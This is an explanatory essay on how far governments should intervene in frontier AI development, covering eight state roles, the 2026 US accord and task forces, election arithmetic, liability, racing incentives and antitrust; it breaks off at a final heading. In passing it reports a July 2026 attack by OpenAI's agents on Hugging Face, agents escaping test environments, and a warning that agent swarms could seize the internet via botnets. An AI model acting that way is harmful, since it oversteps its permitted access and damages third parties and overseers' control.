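# Whether Governments Should Do More or Less in AI Development, and How to Decide Under Uncertainty

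## What roles can a government take in AI development, and which does it take now?

Governments fund artificial intelligence (AI) research, buy the results, prosecute people who use AI to commit crimes, test new models for dangerous abilities and, in some countries, decide whether a model may be released to the public. But private companies build nearly all of the most capable systems. The policy debate is mostly about how much the state should intervene in those companies' work, and governments have to settle it before anyone knows what the technology will be able to do.

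Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model stops being frontier AI when better ones appear. A handful of developers build frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Transformative AI means AI that would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This definition depends only on the AI's effects, not on how it works or whether it resembles a human mind. Frontier AI exists today, but people disagree about whether and when a frontier model will be transformative.

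Deep uncertainty means that people cannot agree on the possible outcomes, their probabilities or how to value them. A fire insurer faces ordinary risk, because past fires give a rate from which to set a premium. AI policy has no such record, and the people who argue about it start from different fears. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that superintelligent AI (AI far smarter than all humans) would go catastrophically wrong if people built it with current methods. He said the median AI researcher in one survey gave something like a 10% chance that the technology kills everyone. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers that danger overblown and worries most about centralised control of AI, since AI will come to filter what people read and hear. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence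 Force' for AI Policy* (2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, as saying in an interview, "The risk of not being first is high." A better estimate of one probability would not resolve these differences. A strict licensing scheme might reassure Scher, but LeCun could see it as the concentration of control he fears, and Clayton could see it as a threat to being first.

### Eight roles, from the least reach to the most

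The roles below run roughly in order of how much of a developer's freedom to decide passes to the state.

1. Funder and customer. The government pays for research or buys a product, and the developer can decline the money. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.
2. Enforcer of general law. Prosecutors and regulators apply laws on fraud, competition, privacy or trade that were on the books before modern AI. On 5 November 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment alleging that generative AI had served as the tool of a large-scale fraud, a case that the law firm Bracewell notes in Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).
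3. Collector of information. The government requires or asks companies to disclose what they are building and what has gone wrong. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies that offer companion chatbots to explain how they test for harm to children.
4. Tester and standard-setter. Officials examine models themselves and publish methods for doing so. President Donald Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that encourages developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).
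5. Rule-maker. A legislature or agency writes binding duties specifically for AI, as the European Union did in its AI Act of 2024.
6. Licensor. A company needs permission before it may act. In China, a provider of generative AI to the public whose service could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. The Chinese authorities call the procedure filing, though in practice it works much like a licence.
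7. Shareholder. The state buys part of a company, and gains a share of its profits and sometimes a vote. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025.
8. Owner and operator. The state runs the developer itself. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, built the Falcon family of language models.

The order is only approximate. A government that is a company's largest customer may have more influence over it than one that owns a tenth of its shares but stays out of its management. Licensing can also range from a formality that every applicant passes to a real power to refuse.

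### More of one role, less of another

A government can do more in one of the eight roles while doing less in another, so its involvement in AI can't be measured on a single scale. In the first quarter of 2026, the US Justice Department tried to reduce the number of rules on AI developers at home while it policed the movement of AI hardware abroad. On 9 January, Attorney General Pam Bondi announced a task force to challenge state AI laws that the administration thought inconsistent with its policy. In March, according to Bracewell, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against three defendants over an alleged conspiracy to divert servers with advanced US AI technology to China, in violation of export controls.

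The campaign against state AI laws is also hard to classify as government doing more or less. If it succeeds, government as a whole will do less, because companies will face fewer rules, but the federal government will have a larger role in deciding who may write them. A supporter of strict federal regulation and an opponent of all AI regulation could both want to stop states from regulating AI.

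One role can also substitute for another. A government that tests models before release, even if developers only agree to the tests voluntarily, can cite that testing in response to calls for licensing. Voluntary commitments by companies can reduce the pressure on a legislature to act. The number of roles a government takes is therefore a poor guide to how tightly it constrains developers. The following table shows what the four most closely watched governments do in each role as of December 2026.

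| Role | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder and customer | Defence contracts with leading developers; research grants | Money for public supercomputers and AI research | Money for public computing and AI research | State investment funds; support for computing |
| Enforcer of general law | Fraud, consumer and export-control law | Data protection and competition law | Existing regulators, each in its own field | Cybersecurity, data and content law |
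| Collector of information | Orders to particular companies; no general federal duty on frontier developers | Duty to document the most capable models and report serious incidents | Mostly by agreement with developers | Registry of algorithms; filings before launch |
| Tester and standard-setter | Voluntary access before release | AI Office may evaluate general-purpose models | AI Security Institute tests by agreement | National standards; safety tests as part of filing |
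| Rule-maker | No federal law on frontier models; the executive opposes many state laws | AI Act, which applies in stages | No general AI law | Binding rules on algorithms, generative services and labelling |
| Licensor | None for models; export licences for advanced chips | No general licence for models; checks before sale for some high-risk uses | None for models | Assessment and registration of many public generative services |
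| Shareholder | Stake in Intel | None in a frontier developer at Union level; France's public investment bank holds shares in Mistral | Public funds invest in start-ups | State funds hold shares in several developers |
| Owner and operator | National laboratories run supercomputers; no frontier developer | Publicly owned supercomputers; no frontier developer | Publicly funded supercomputers; no frontier developer | State-backed laboratories build models; private firms lead |

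The four governments differ most in the middle rows of the table. All four spend money on AI and enforce general laws that apply to it. China requires approval before many services reach the public, the EU imposes binding duties but requires no general licence, and the UK tests models without a general statute requiring or authorising the tests. The United States is the hardest to place. It has the most frontier developers working under its law, and in the second half of 2026 its government fairly quickly added commitments and coordinating bodies, but no binding federal rule for frontier models.

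### The American position: testing by invitation

Before the autumn, the main federal instrument was the June order. It was weaker than earlier drafts, with 30 days of early access instead of 90. Washington Technology reports that certain operators of critical infrastructure would also get access in that period, presumably so that they could find weaknesses before attackers do. TVW describes the arrangement as a voluntary partnership in which US intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists classified benchmarking among the order's provisions in its entry *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, but that summary was written by a machine and the database's editors had not yet checked it.

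In September 2026 a coalition of groups asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), argues that Congress needs to see the framework while it works on turning guardrails into law, and that the public must be able to oversee the government's review of models. There are good reasons to keep some tests secret, since publishing a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks could itself help an attacker. But unless the general procedure is public, outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed a demanding review or officials barely looked at it.

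The White House also has a broader policy paper, which AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) records as a proposal that had not been enacted, based on a copy from 1 July.

### The White House accord of 29 September

Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives the accord's formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and lists the company signatories: Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Elon Musk for xAI.

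The companies promised four layers of control:

- monitoring of what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats and to models that break into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works and sees that problems get fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment;
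- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees the fixes through.

None of this is law, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Each company apparently has to find its own auditor and agree with it on what to examine, so two companies could both keep their word and do very different amounts of checking. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly and develop common standards, which might reduce these differences over time.

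The government took on almost none of the eight roles. It gained no right to see the auditors' reports and no power to act on them. It did obtain a public statement by six rival companies that these controls are necessary, which could matter later. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord at length, including its concession that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A company that has signed that text will find it awkward to tell Congress that an audit requirement is unworkable.

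On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI", as far as the law allows. In American federal documents since then, "super intelligence" can therefore mean any AI, whereas researchers such as Scher use it for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability. The order also calls for a proposed federal definition of SI within 60 days, according to Business Standard. A definition could have more effect than the renaming, because any later rule on "SI" would need one to establish whom it covers.

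### Two task forces

On 4 October Trump put Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles the federal workforce. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

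The Force coordinates federal work and has no reported power to command a developer. Trump said its purpose is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" while protecting Americans' interests, and that it would consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. STL.News, citing Reuters, says the Force has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend in a report what role the federal government should play. That period ends on 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. The Force will also look at how companies and agencies now report AI-related breaches and hacks, and at what the government could do better under its existing powers.

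A review of incident response that is limited to existing powers can recommend that agencies share reports faster or use current statutes more fully. If it found that no statute requires developers to report serious incidents, Congress would have to create that requirement.

The Justice Department established a second body, the Super Intelligence Task Force, in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. Its co-chairs are the Associate Attorney General and an Associate Deputy Attorney General, and its members include representatives of the FBI and the National Security Division. Bracewell set out six functions: to organise the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI, keep its offices from interfering with one another's cases, recommend enforcement priorities, work with Clayton's Force, take over the January task force on state laws, and draft guidance on prosecution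 and on how to judge a company's compliance efforts.

The threats listed in the memorandum are misuse of AI by foreign states and actors they sponsor, by transnational criminal organisations, and by people or companies engaged in fraud and other unlawful conduct. The task force is also to advise on legislative proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Both parts are consistent with the view that government should enforce general law vigorously but be reluctant to write new law. The merger of the January task force fits this view too, since the lawyers who contest state AI rules now work in the same body as those who coordinate prosecutions for misuse.

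Coordination may even reduce enforcement in the short run. The task force has asked department offices to notify it when they want to open an AI investigation and before they bring charges or settle. Bracewell finds no separate approval requirement in this request, but expects the notifications to slow investigations somewhat and give defence lawyers another office to lobby.

### What the November election changed

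Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. By 2 December they had won at least 259 of the 435 House seats, with three races undecided (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). Republicans won at least 173 (The Korea Times, 2026, *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats*). Democrats will have a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate, where the Alaska race settled the final count two weeks after election day (CBS News, 2026, *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election*). The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027.

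Trump can still veto bills, so an AI bill he opposes has to clear several thresholds. Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, sets them out in an episode on the new Congress. The arithmetic below applies those thresholds to the latest seat counts, assuming that every member votes and no Democrat defects.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | at least 259 | none |
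| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | at least 259 | 31, or 28 if Democrats win all three open races |

Overriding a veto would require a quarter of Republican senators and nearly a fifth of House Republicans to vote against a president of their own party. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes. He names Josh Hawley and John Kennedy among the Republican senators who have pushed for action, and cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want AI safety rules even if they slow development. But he doubts that two-thirds of both chambers would back a strong bill at current levels of concern. His doubt seems well placed, because members who support a policy in a poll or committee hearing have often declined to override a president's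 veto of it.

The election is also weak evidence of how the new members will vote on AI. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reports that the cost of living and perceived corruption shaped the campaign, and The Korea Times adds the war with Iran. Even Wiblin, who believes AI contributed to the backlash, ranks it only fourth or fifth among the causes. The Democrats' plan for their first 100 days focuses on living costs, health coverage and oversight of the administration.

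Congress can still change a good deal even if neither party has the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. Some narrow measures might attract enough Republican votes to make a veto pointless. Wiblin suggests security requirements against the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), tighter export controls and action against chip smuggling. He is less sure that whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting would get the votes. Congress can also attach provisions to must-pass bills, such as the 12 annual spending bills that fund the government. The first provision Wiblin suggests is funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models. He considers must-pass bills hard to veto, though Trump vetoed the annual defence bill in December 2020 and Congress overrode him.

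The Senate's power over appointments gives Democrats some further influence. Republicans hold 44 seats, so even with the vice president's tie-breaking vote, a nominee needs at least six Democratic votes. Committees in both chambers can also call company staff to testify under oath about models in training, the computing power used to train them, and unpublished safety test results.

These routes cover only some of the eight roles. Hearings would let Congress collect information itself, and an appropriation for CAISI would strengthen the government's role as a tester. A binding limit on how a company trains or releases its models would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Wiblin, who wants the race between developers to slow down, guesses that only another incident at least as shocking as the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging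 Face would produce his signature or an override. Trump has sounded slightly more open to compromise. He told an interviewer before the vote that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats took Congress, but NPR reports that he then said "at some point we'll probably make deals."

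## What could go wrong if governments stayed out?

Governments could stay out of AI development with little harm if self-interest already led developers to take as much care as everyone else would want. People who want closer government oversight give five reasons to doubt that it does: harm to third parties, competitive pressure that no developer can escape on its own, information that only developers hold, military and security uses, and democratic accountability. These reasons support different roles for the state, so someone could accept one and reject the rest.

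### Harm to third parties

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion can gain $20 billion from a risky step, such as skipping some safety tests to release a model sooner. The step has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in harm, mostly to people who are neither the developer's customers nor its shareholders. The probability and the harm are hypothetical, but the company's size is realistic. Anthropic and OpenAI filed confidentially in the summer of 2026 to go public at valuations of $1 trillion or more, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*.

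| | Society | Developer, if liable for all harm | Developer, if liable for none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the step | $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Loss if it goes wrong | $5 trillion | $1 trillion | $0 |
| Expected loss (1% of that) | $50 billion | $10 billion | $0 |
| Net result | −$30 billion | +$10 billion | +$20 billion |

The developer cannot pay more than it is worth, even if a court orders it to pay for everything. Its owners therefore expect to lose at most $10 billion, and they go ahead. They would stop only if they had more than $2 trillion at stake. However, the table includes only the developer's gain as a benefit. If the step also brought other people more than $30 billion in benefits, society would gain overall too.

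Liability works better when the company can pay. If a step has the same $20 billion gain but a 5% chance of $500 billion in harm, the developer and society both face an expected loss of $25 billion. That exceeds the gain, so the developer has its own reason to stop. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) favours full civil liability for negligent releases, along with certified containment of test environments and rapid incident reporting. It questions whether stopping an agent from escaping a badly configured test environment requires a global agreement on the pace of AI.

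Liability would probably be enough to cover damage on the scale of the July attack on Hugging Face. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A trillion-dollar company could perhaps pay for that, but not for a disaster ten times as large. And if liability depends on negligence, a developer that followed normal industry practice might owe nothing, even if the whole industry was careless.

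Insurance could partly solve this problem. At a 1% risk, a fair premium for $5 trillion of cover would be $50 billion, and the developer would drop the step. The developer would never buy this cover voluntarily, because its own expected loss is only $10 billion, so the state would have to make insurance compulsory. Cover of slightly more than $1 trillion would be enough in this example, because the premium and the developer's own expected loss would together exceed $20 billion. That is still an enormous policy for any insurer to write, and the insurer could go bankrupt too.

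Neither remedy determines how likely the harm is. If the developer and its insurer both believe the risk is 0.1%, full cover costs $5 billion and the developer takes the step, even if the true risk is higher. Payments also can't compensate people who have died.

According to Clubic, Mark Zuckerberg has argued that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. This is a good argument about harm to buyers, but it doesn't address harm to third parties like Hugging Face, which suffered from another company's test.

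The argument from third-party harm supports having the state enforce general law when a developer can pay for the losses it causes. If the losses would be too large for the developer to pay, the argument supports having the state set rules or issue licences, so that it can act before the developer does. Amodei has asked for something close to this second approach. *Alex Amadori's Shortform* quotes a passage in which Amodei compares frontier models to aeroplanes and wants the state to block or reverse the release of any that fail high safety standards.

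### Competition that no developer can leave alone

Competition may push a developer to race even if it wants to be careful. Suppose two developers compete for a market worth $100 billion. If they move at the same speed, each gets half. If one races while the other slows down, the racer gets $80 billion and the other gets $20 billion. Each developer that races also raises the risk of an accident that would set back the whole industry, which costs both developers an expected $15 billion each. The table shows what they earn, in billions of dollars.

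| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A 50, B 50 | A 5, B 65 |
| **A races** | A 65, B 5 | A 20, B 20 |

Whatever B does, A earns $15 billion more by racing, and the same holds for B. So both race and earn $20 billion each, although each would have earned $50 billion if both had slowed down. A government could change the result with a penalty of more than $15 billion for racing. Each developer would then do better to slow down, and would know that its rival had the same reason to.

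The trap depends on what developers believe about the danger. Racing always wins a developer an extra $30 billion of the market, so if the expected cost of an accident to each company were above $30 billion, both would slow down without state intervention. But they may disagree about that cost. If A puts it at $40 billion and B at $5 billion, A slows down, B races, and A loses most of the market. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a related result that taxes fall short when developers' beliefs about risk differ.

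The record fits this model only partly. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no developer paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) attributes this to each company's doubt that the others would follow. Amodei, however, says he saw little sense in a pause at the time because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. OpenAI did pause some training by itself after the July attack, so competition doesn't rule out every unilateral slowdown, but examples of a developer giving up a lead for long are harder to find.

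### What the developers have asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to control the speed of automated AI research. More than 1,171 people eventually signed, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

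The signatories wanted the means to slow down later. They did not ask for a pause, as Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* points out. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally. The signatures show that some of the people who run the research are worried, but because people chose whether to sign, the count can't be used to estimate what share of all employees agree.

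OpenAI's response was more guarded than that of some of its staff. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* quotes a post in which the company wrote that the world would need to pace AI if acceleration became high enough "at some point in the future".

Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors, and that the July attack could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. He proposed three steps:

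1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
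3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with attention to how anyone could verify compliance.

Training would continue under this plan. Amodei wants developers to take enough time to make models safe, and evaluators to have time to confirm it. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes a later passage of the essay, in which he calls regulating all US frontier companies the most effective method, because it also covers those unwilling to cooperate.

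We can mostly only guess how much safer a slower or more careful race would be. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, describes a scenario in which a developer running at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. A regulator then moves computing power from customers to safety research, with most of the shift early on. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period of fast development, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. Gan describes the risk figures as assumptions for a scenario, not estimates. The model also has only one developer, which faces a deadline instead of a rival. Still, it gives a figure for how much service customers would lose in exchange for lower risk, and a company that made this shift alone would be taking computing power away from its own paying customers.

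OpenAI asked for binding rules three days before Amodei's essay. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national safety rules that depend on what a model can do, including common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports. He wanted the rules to apply only to the handful of well-resourced laboratories at the frontier. In the meantime, he endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had not supported before, and he attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities.

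### Why the developers cannot simply sign a contract

A contract between the developers could in principle replace a government rule. The main obstacle in the United States is competition law, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harms, but they condemn some kinds outright, typically agreements to limit output.

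Felstead argues that a court could treat a joint pause as an illegal agreement, because rivals would be agreeing not to develop and release products. Firm commitments, mutual checks and penalties for cheating would make a pause work, but they would also help prove that such an agreement existed. Safety may be no defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a justification for an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding. A company that lost such a case could owe three times the damages.

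Several current and former officials think an antitrust exemption is unnecessary. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* that the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. The division's current head has offered to meet any developer with a concern. Lehane also saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

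Much of this disagreement goes away if we separate sharing safety information from agreeing on speed. Mondaq notes that the government's 2014 policy on sharing cybersecurity information is a useful model for sharing information about technical threats, but does not necessarily cover the pace of development or the timing of releases. Similarly, Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says a court would view joint investment in safety research, with each company choosing its own timetable, very differently from a promise to slow down together. The payoff table calls for the promise to slow down. Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that orders developers to stop at specified thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The antitrust problem is therefore another reason for the state to make the rules.

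### Information that only developers hold

Liability, insurance and penalties for racing all require someone outside the company to know what it did, but developers choose which safety tests to run and which results to publish. OpenAI claims that a new model design, the looped transformer, did little to make its models harder to monitor, and Wiblin wants Congress to ask for all the experiments behind that claim. He would ask Anthropic what evidence it has that using AI to improve AI is safe.

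Employees of AI companies know more than outsiders but may be unable to share what they know. In a 2024 open letter, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*).

Amodei's embedded evaluators, which he compares to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, would help. But Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators paid by the company they examine also have a reason to keep it happy, even if their staff are honest. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion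 over five years.

This argument supports having governments both collect information from developers and test AI systems. Requiring developers to disclose information is cheaper than testing, but it reveals only what they have already looked for. If officials suspect a danger that no developer has measured, they would have to run tests themselves.

### Military and security uses

A developer will spend roughly as much on protecting its models as it would lose from a theft, but a theft that strengthens a foreign army could do far more harm to the country. Wiblin considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing model weights from US companies, which would give it fuller access to frontier models than the US government has. Even a modest chance of this would justify security rules.

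The US government has already acted on security grounds, with few rules to guide it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had spent two months in mid-2026 restricting and selectively releasing frontier models. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers after officials assessed its capabilities. The United States has no licensing law for AI models, but for a few weeks its officials did much of what a licensing agency would do. With clear rules, the companies would at least have known what to expect.

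National security is therefore a reason for the state to test and license AI, but the state won't necessarily be more cautious than the companies. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models to watch Americans on a mass scale or to run weapons that kill without human control, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk". Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then urged their own companies to resist similar pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits than Anthropic did, which is a reason to keep the agency that tests models separate from the one that buys them for war.

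### Democratic accountability

Even if developers were careful, open and free to cooperate, a few unelected executives would still be deciding how fast to introduce a technology that could change everyone's work and safety. OpenAI accepts this concern in principle. MLex's *OpenAI says democratic governments need to determine AI safeguards* (2026) quotes the company's June statement that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules. Lehane concedes that frontier laboratories now largely set their own rules.

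Proposals to take that power away vary widely in strength. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Common Dreams reports that it would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced development until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency. But accountability does not require a strict law. If Congress debated the matter in public and chose to leave developers alone, voters could still remove the people who made that decision. The argument supports letting the state make the rules, but it does not settle what they should be.

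Polls suggest that the public wants more regulation than it has. Four in five Americans would keep safety rules even if they slowed development, and Wiblin cites a finding that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, writing in Townhall, mentions two polls from September. In one, a majority that included Trump voters favoured an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence. In the other, 63% believed the technology could destroy humanity.

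Neither writer names the pollsters or gives the exact questions or sample sizes, so these figures are rough guides. Wording could change the answers a lot. For example, people told that safety rules might slow development may answer differently if the question also mentions delayed medicines or Chinese competition. The results all point the same way, but none shows whether the public would prefer a licence, a government test or a duty to disclose.

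### Is a voluntary accord enough?

Thayer thinks the public's distrust is a reason for companies to make better commitments, and that the White House accord was the right first step. His best point is that the developers signed within weeks of Amodei's essay, while agencies can take years to write a rule, and AI might change completely in that time. He also expects the accord to make an antitrust exemption unnecessary.

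The accord may help expose developers who cut corners, since outside evaluators could notice, but it does much less to reduce competitive pressure. In the payoff table, a promise with no penalty leaves racing $15 billion more profitable than slowing down, unless customers or investors punish the company that breaks it.

Thayer's next proposal could strongly tempt developers to break a voluntary pledge. He wants a second accord in which developers devote at least 75% of their computing power to serving users. Gan cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That company would have to nearly triple the customers' share, at the expense of the research that keeps it at the frontier. A voluntary pledge is probably enough for measures that require little sacrifice from a developer, but it would be surprising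 if one held when it required a change this large.

### Do companies ask for rules that suit them?

Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission chairman who later joined the Super Intelligence Force, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to rules that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" would write under a waiver. Their suspicion is reasonable, because costly rules can keep new rivals out. The risk that an industry captures its regulator is a serious argument against a larger state role.

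However, this does not refute the case for oversight, because a trillion-dollar company's motives for raising the subject don't affect whether it can pay for $5 trillion in harm. Motives matter more for the details of a rule, where Il Foglio suggests a useful distinction. Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators is credible because it requires Anthropic to spend money and give up confidentiality. The other two steps in Amodei's plan deserve closer scrutiny because they would also bind competitors.

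Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares much of the suspicion but draws the opposite conclusion. Anthropic's chief executive called for restraint while the company was preparing to sell shares and telling investors of a potential $30 trillion market. Karpf argues that this conflict of interest is why the AI industry should not regulate itself. On this view, distrust of the companies is a reason for legislators to also listen to smaller developers and independent researchers before writing the rules. They would hear some disagreement about the details. For example, several bills exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, but Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden.

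## What could go wrong if governments stepped in?

The start-ups' complaint about revenue exemptions is part of a wider argument that rules for frontier AI could do more damage than they prevent. Adam Thierer, of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, makes this argument because he distrusts requiring advance permission for any new technology. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a narrower reason, which is that they expect AI to spread slowly enough for ordinary institutions to cope.

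### Permissionless innovation

Thierer argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models, unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. Existing law would deal with any problems that arise. Winter and Bullock write in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that, for AI, this means the state enforces existing laws and helps industry set voluntary standards.

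One argument against intervention is that nobody knows in advance which products will work. When thousands of firms try different things, most fail, and the rest show what people want. An agency that has to approve each attempt learns less, because it mostly sees proposals from companies that can afford to apply. According to an R Street Institute essay, the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms a few years ago.

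### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor made their case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They call AI "normal", but in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) they say they expect it eventually to automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines took over most physical work. They expect this to take decades, because companies have to build products around a new capability, reorganise their work and learn to trust the results before it changes the economy. Failures show up during this process, while they are still small.

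Attackers do not have to reorganise anything, so slow adoption offers no protection against misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do. They point to software security, where automated tools have for years found flaws at a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but they mainly helped defenders, who have deeper access to their own systems and can fix the flaws they find.

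They therefore recommend resilience, which means preparing for harm in advance so that it does less damage. Governments would fund research on risks, protect whistleblowers, require incident reports, hire technical staff, and help hospitals and power grid operators use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems. Laboratories that make synthetic DNA would screen orders for dangerous sequences. All these measures would help even if AI turned out to be less dangerous than people fear.

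Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. Nonproliferation policies include requiring licences to build models and banning open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They object that this approach relies on a single barrier, leaving no other protection if someone steals the weights or training becomes cheap.

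Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want a much more active state than Thierer does. They don't want it to license AI, but they do want it to provide more funding and collect more information. They acknowledge that resilience is difficult to achieve because Congress has to pay for it and many agencies have to work together, and the US federal government is bad at both. A president, by contrast, can restrict a model almost alone. If the country follows their advice against restrictions but Congress never funds the hospitals' defences, it will have neither form of protection.

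### Officials know less than developers

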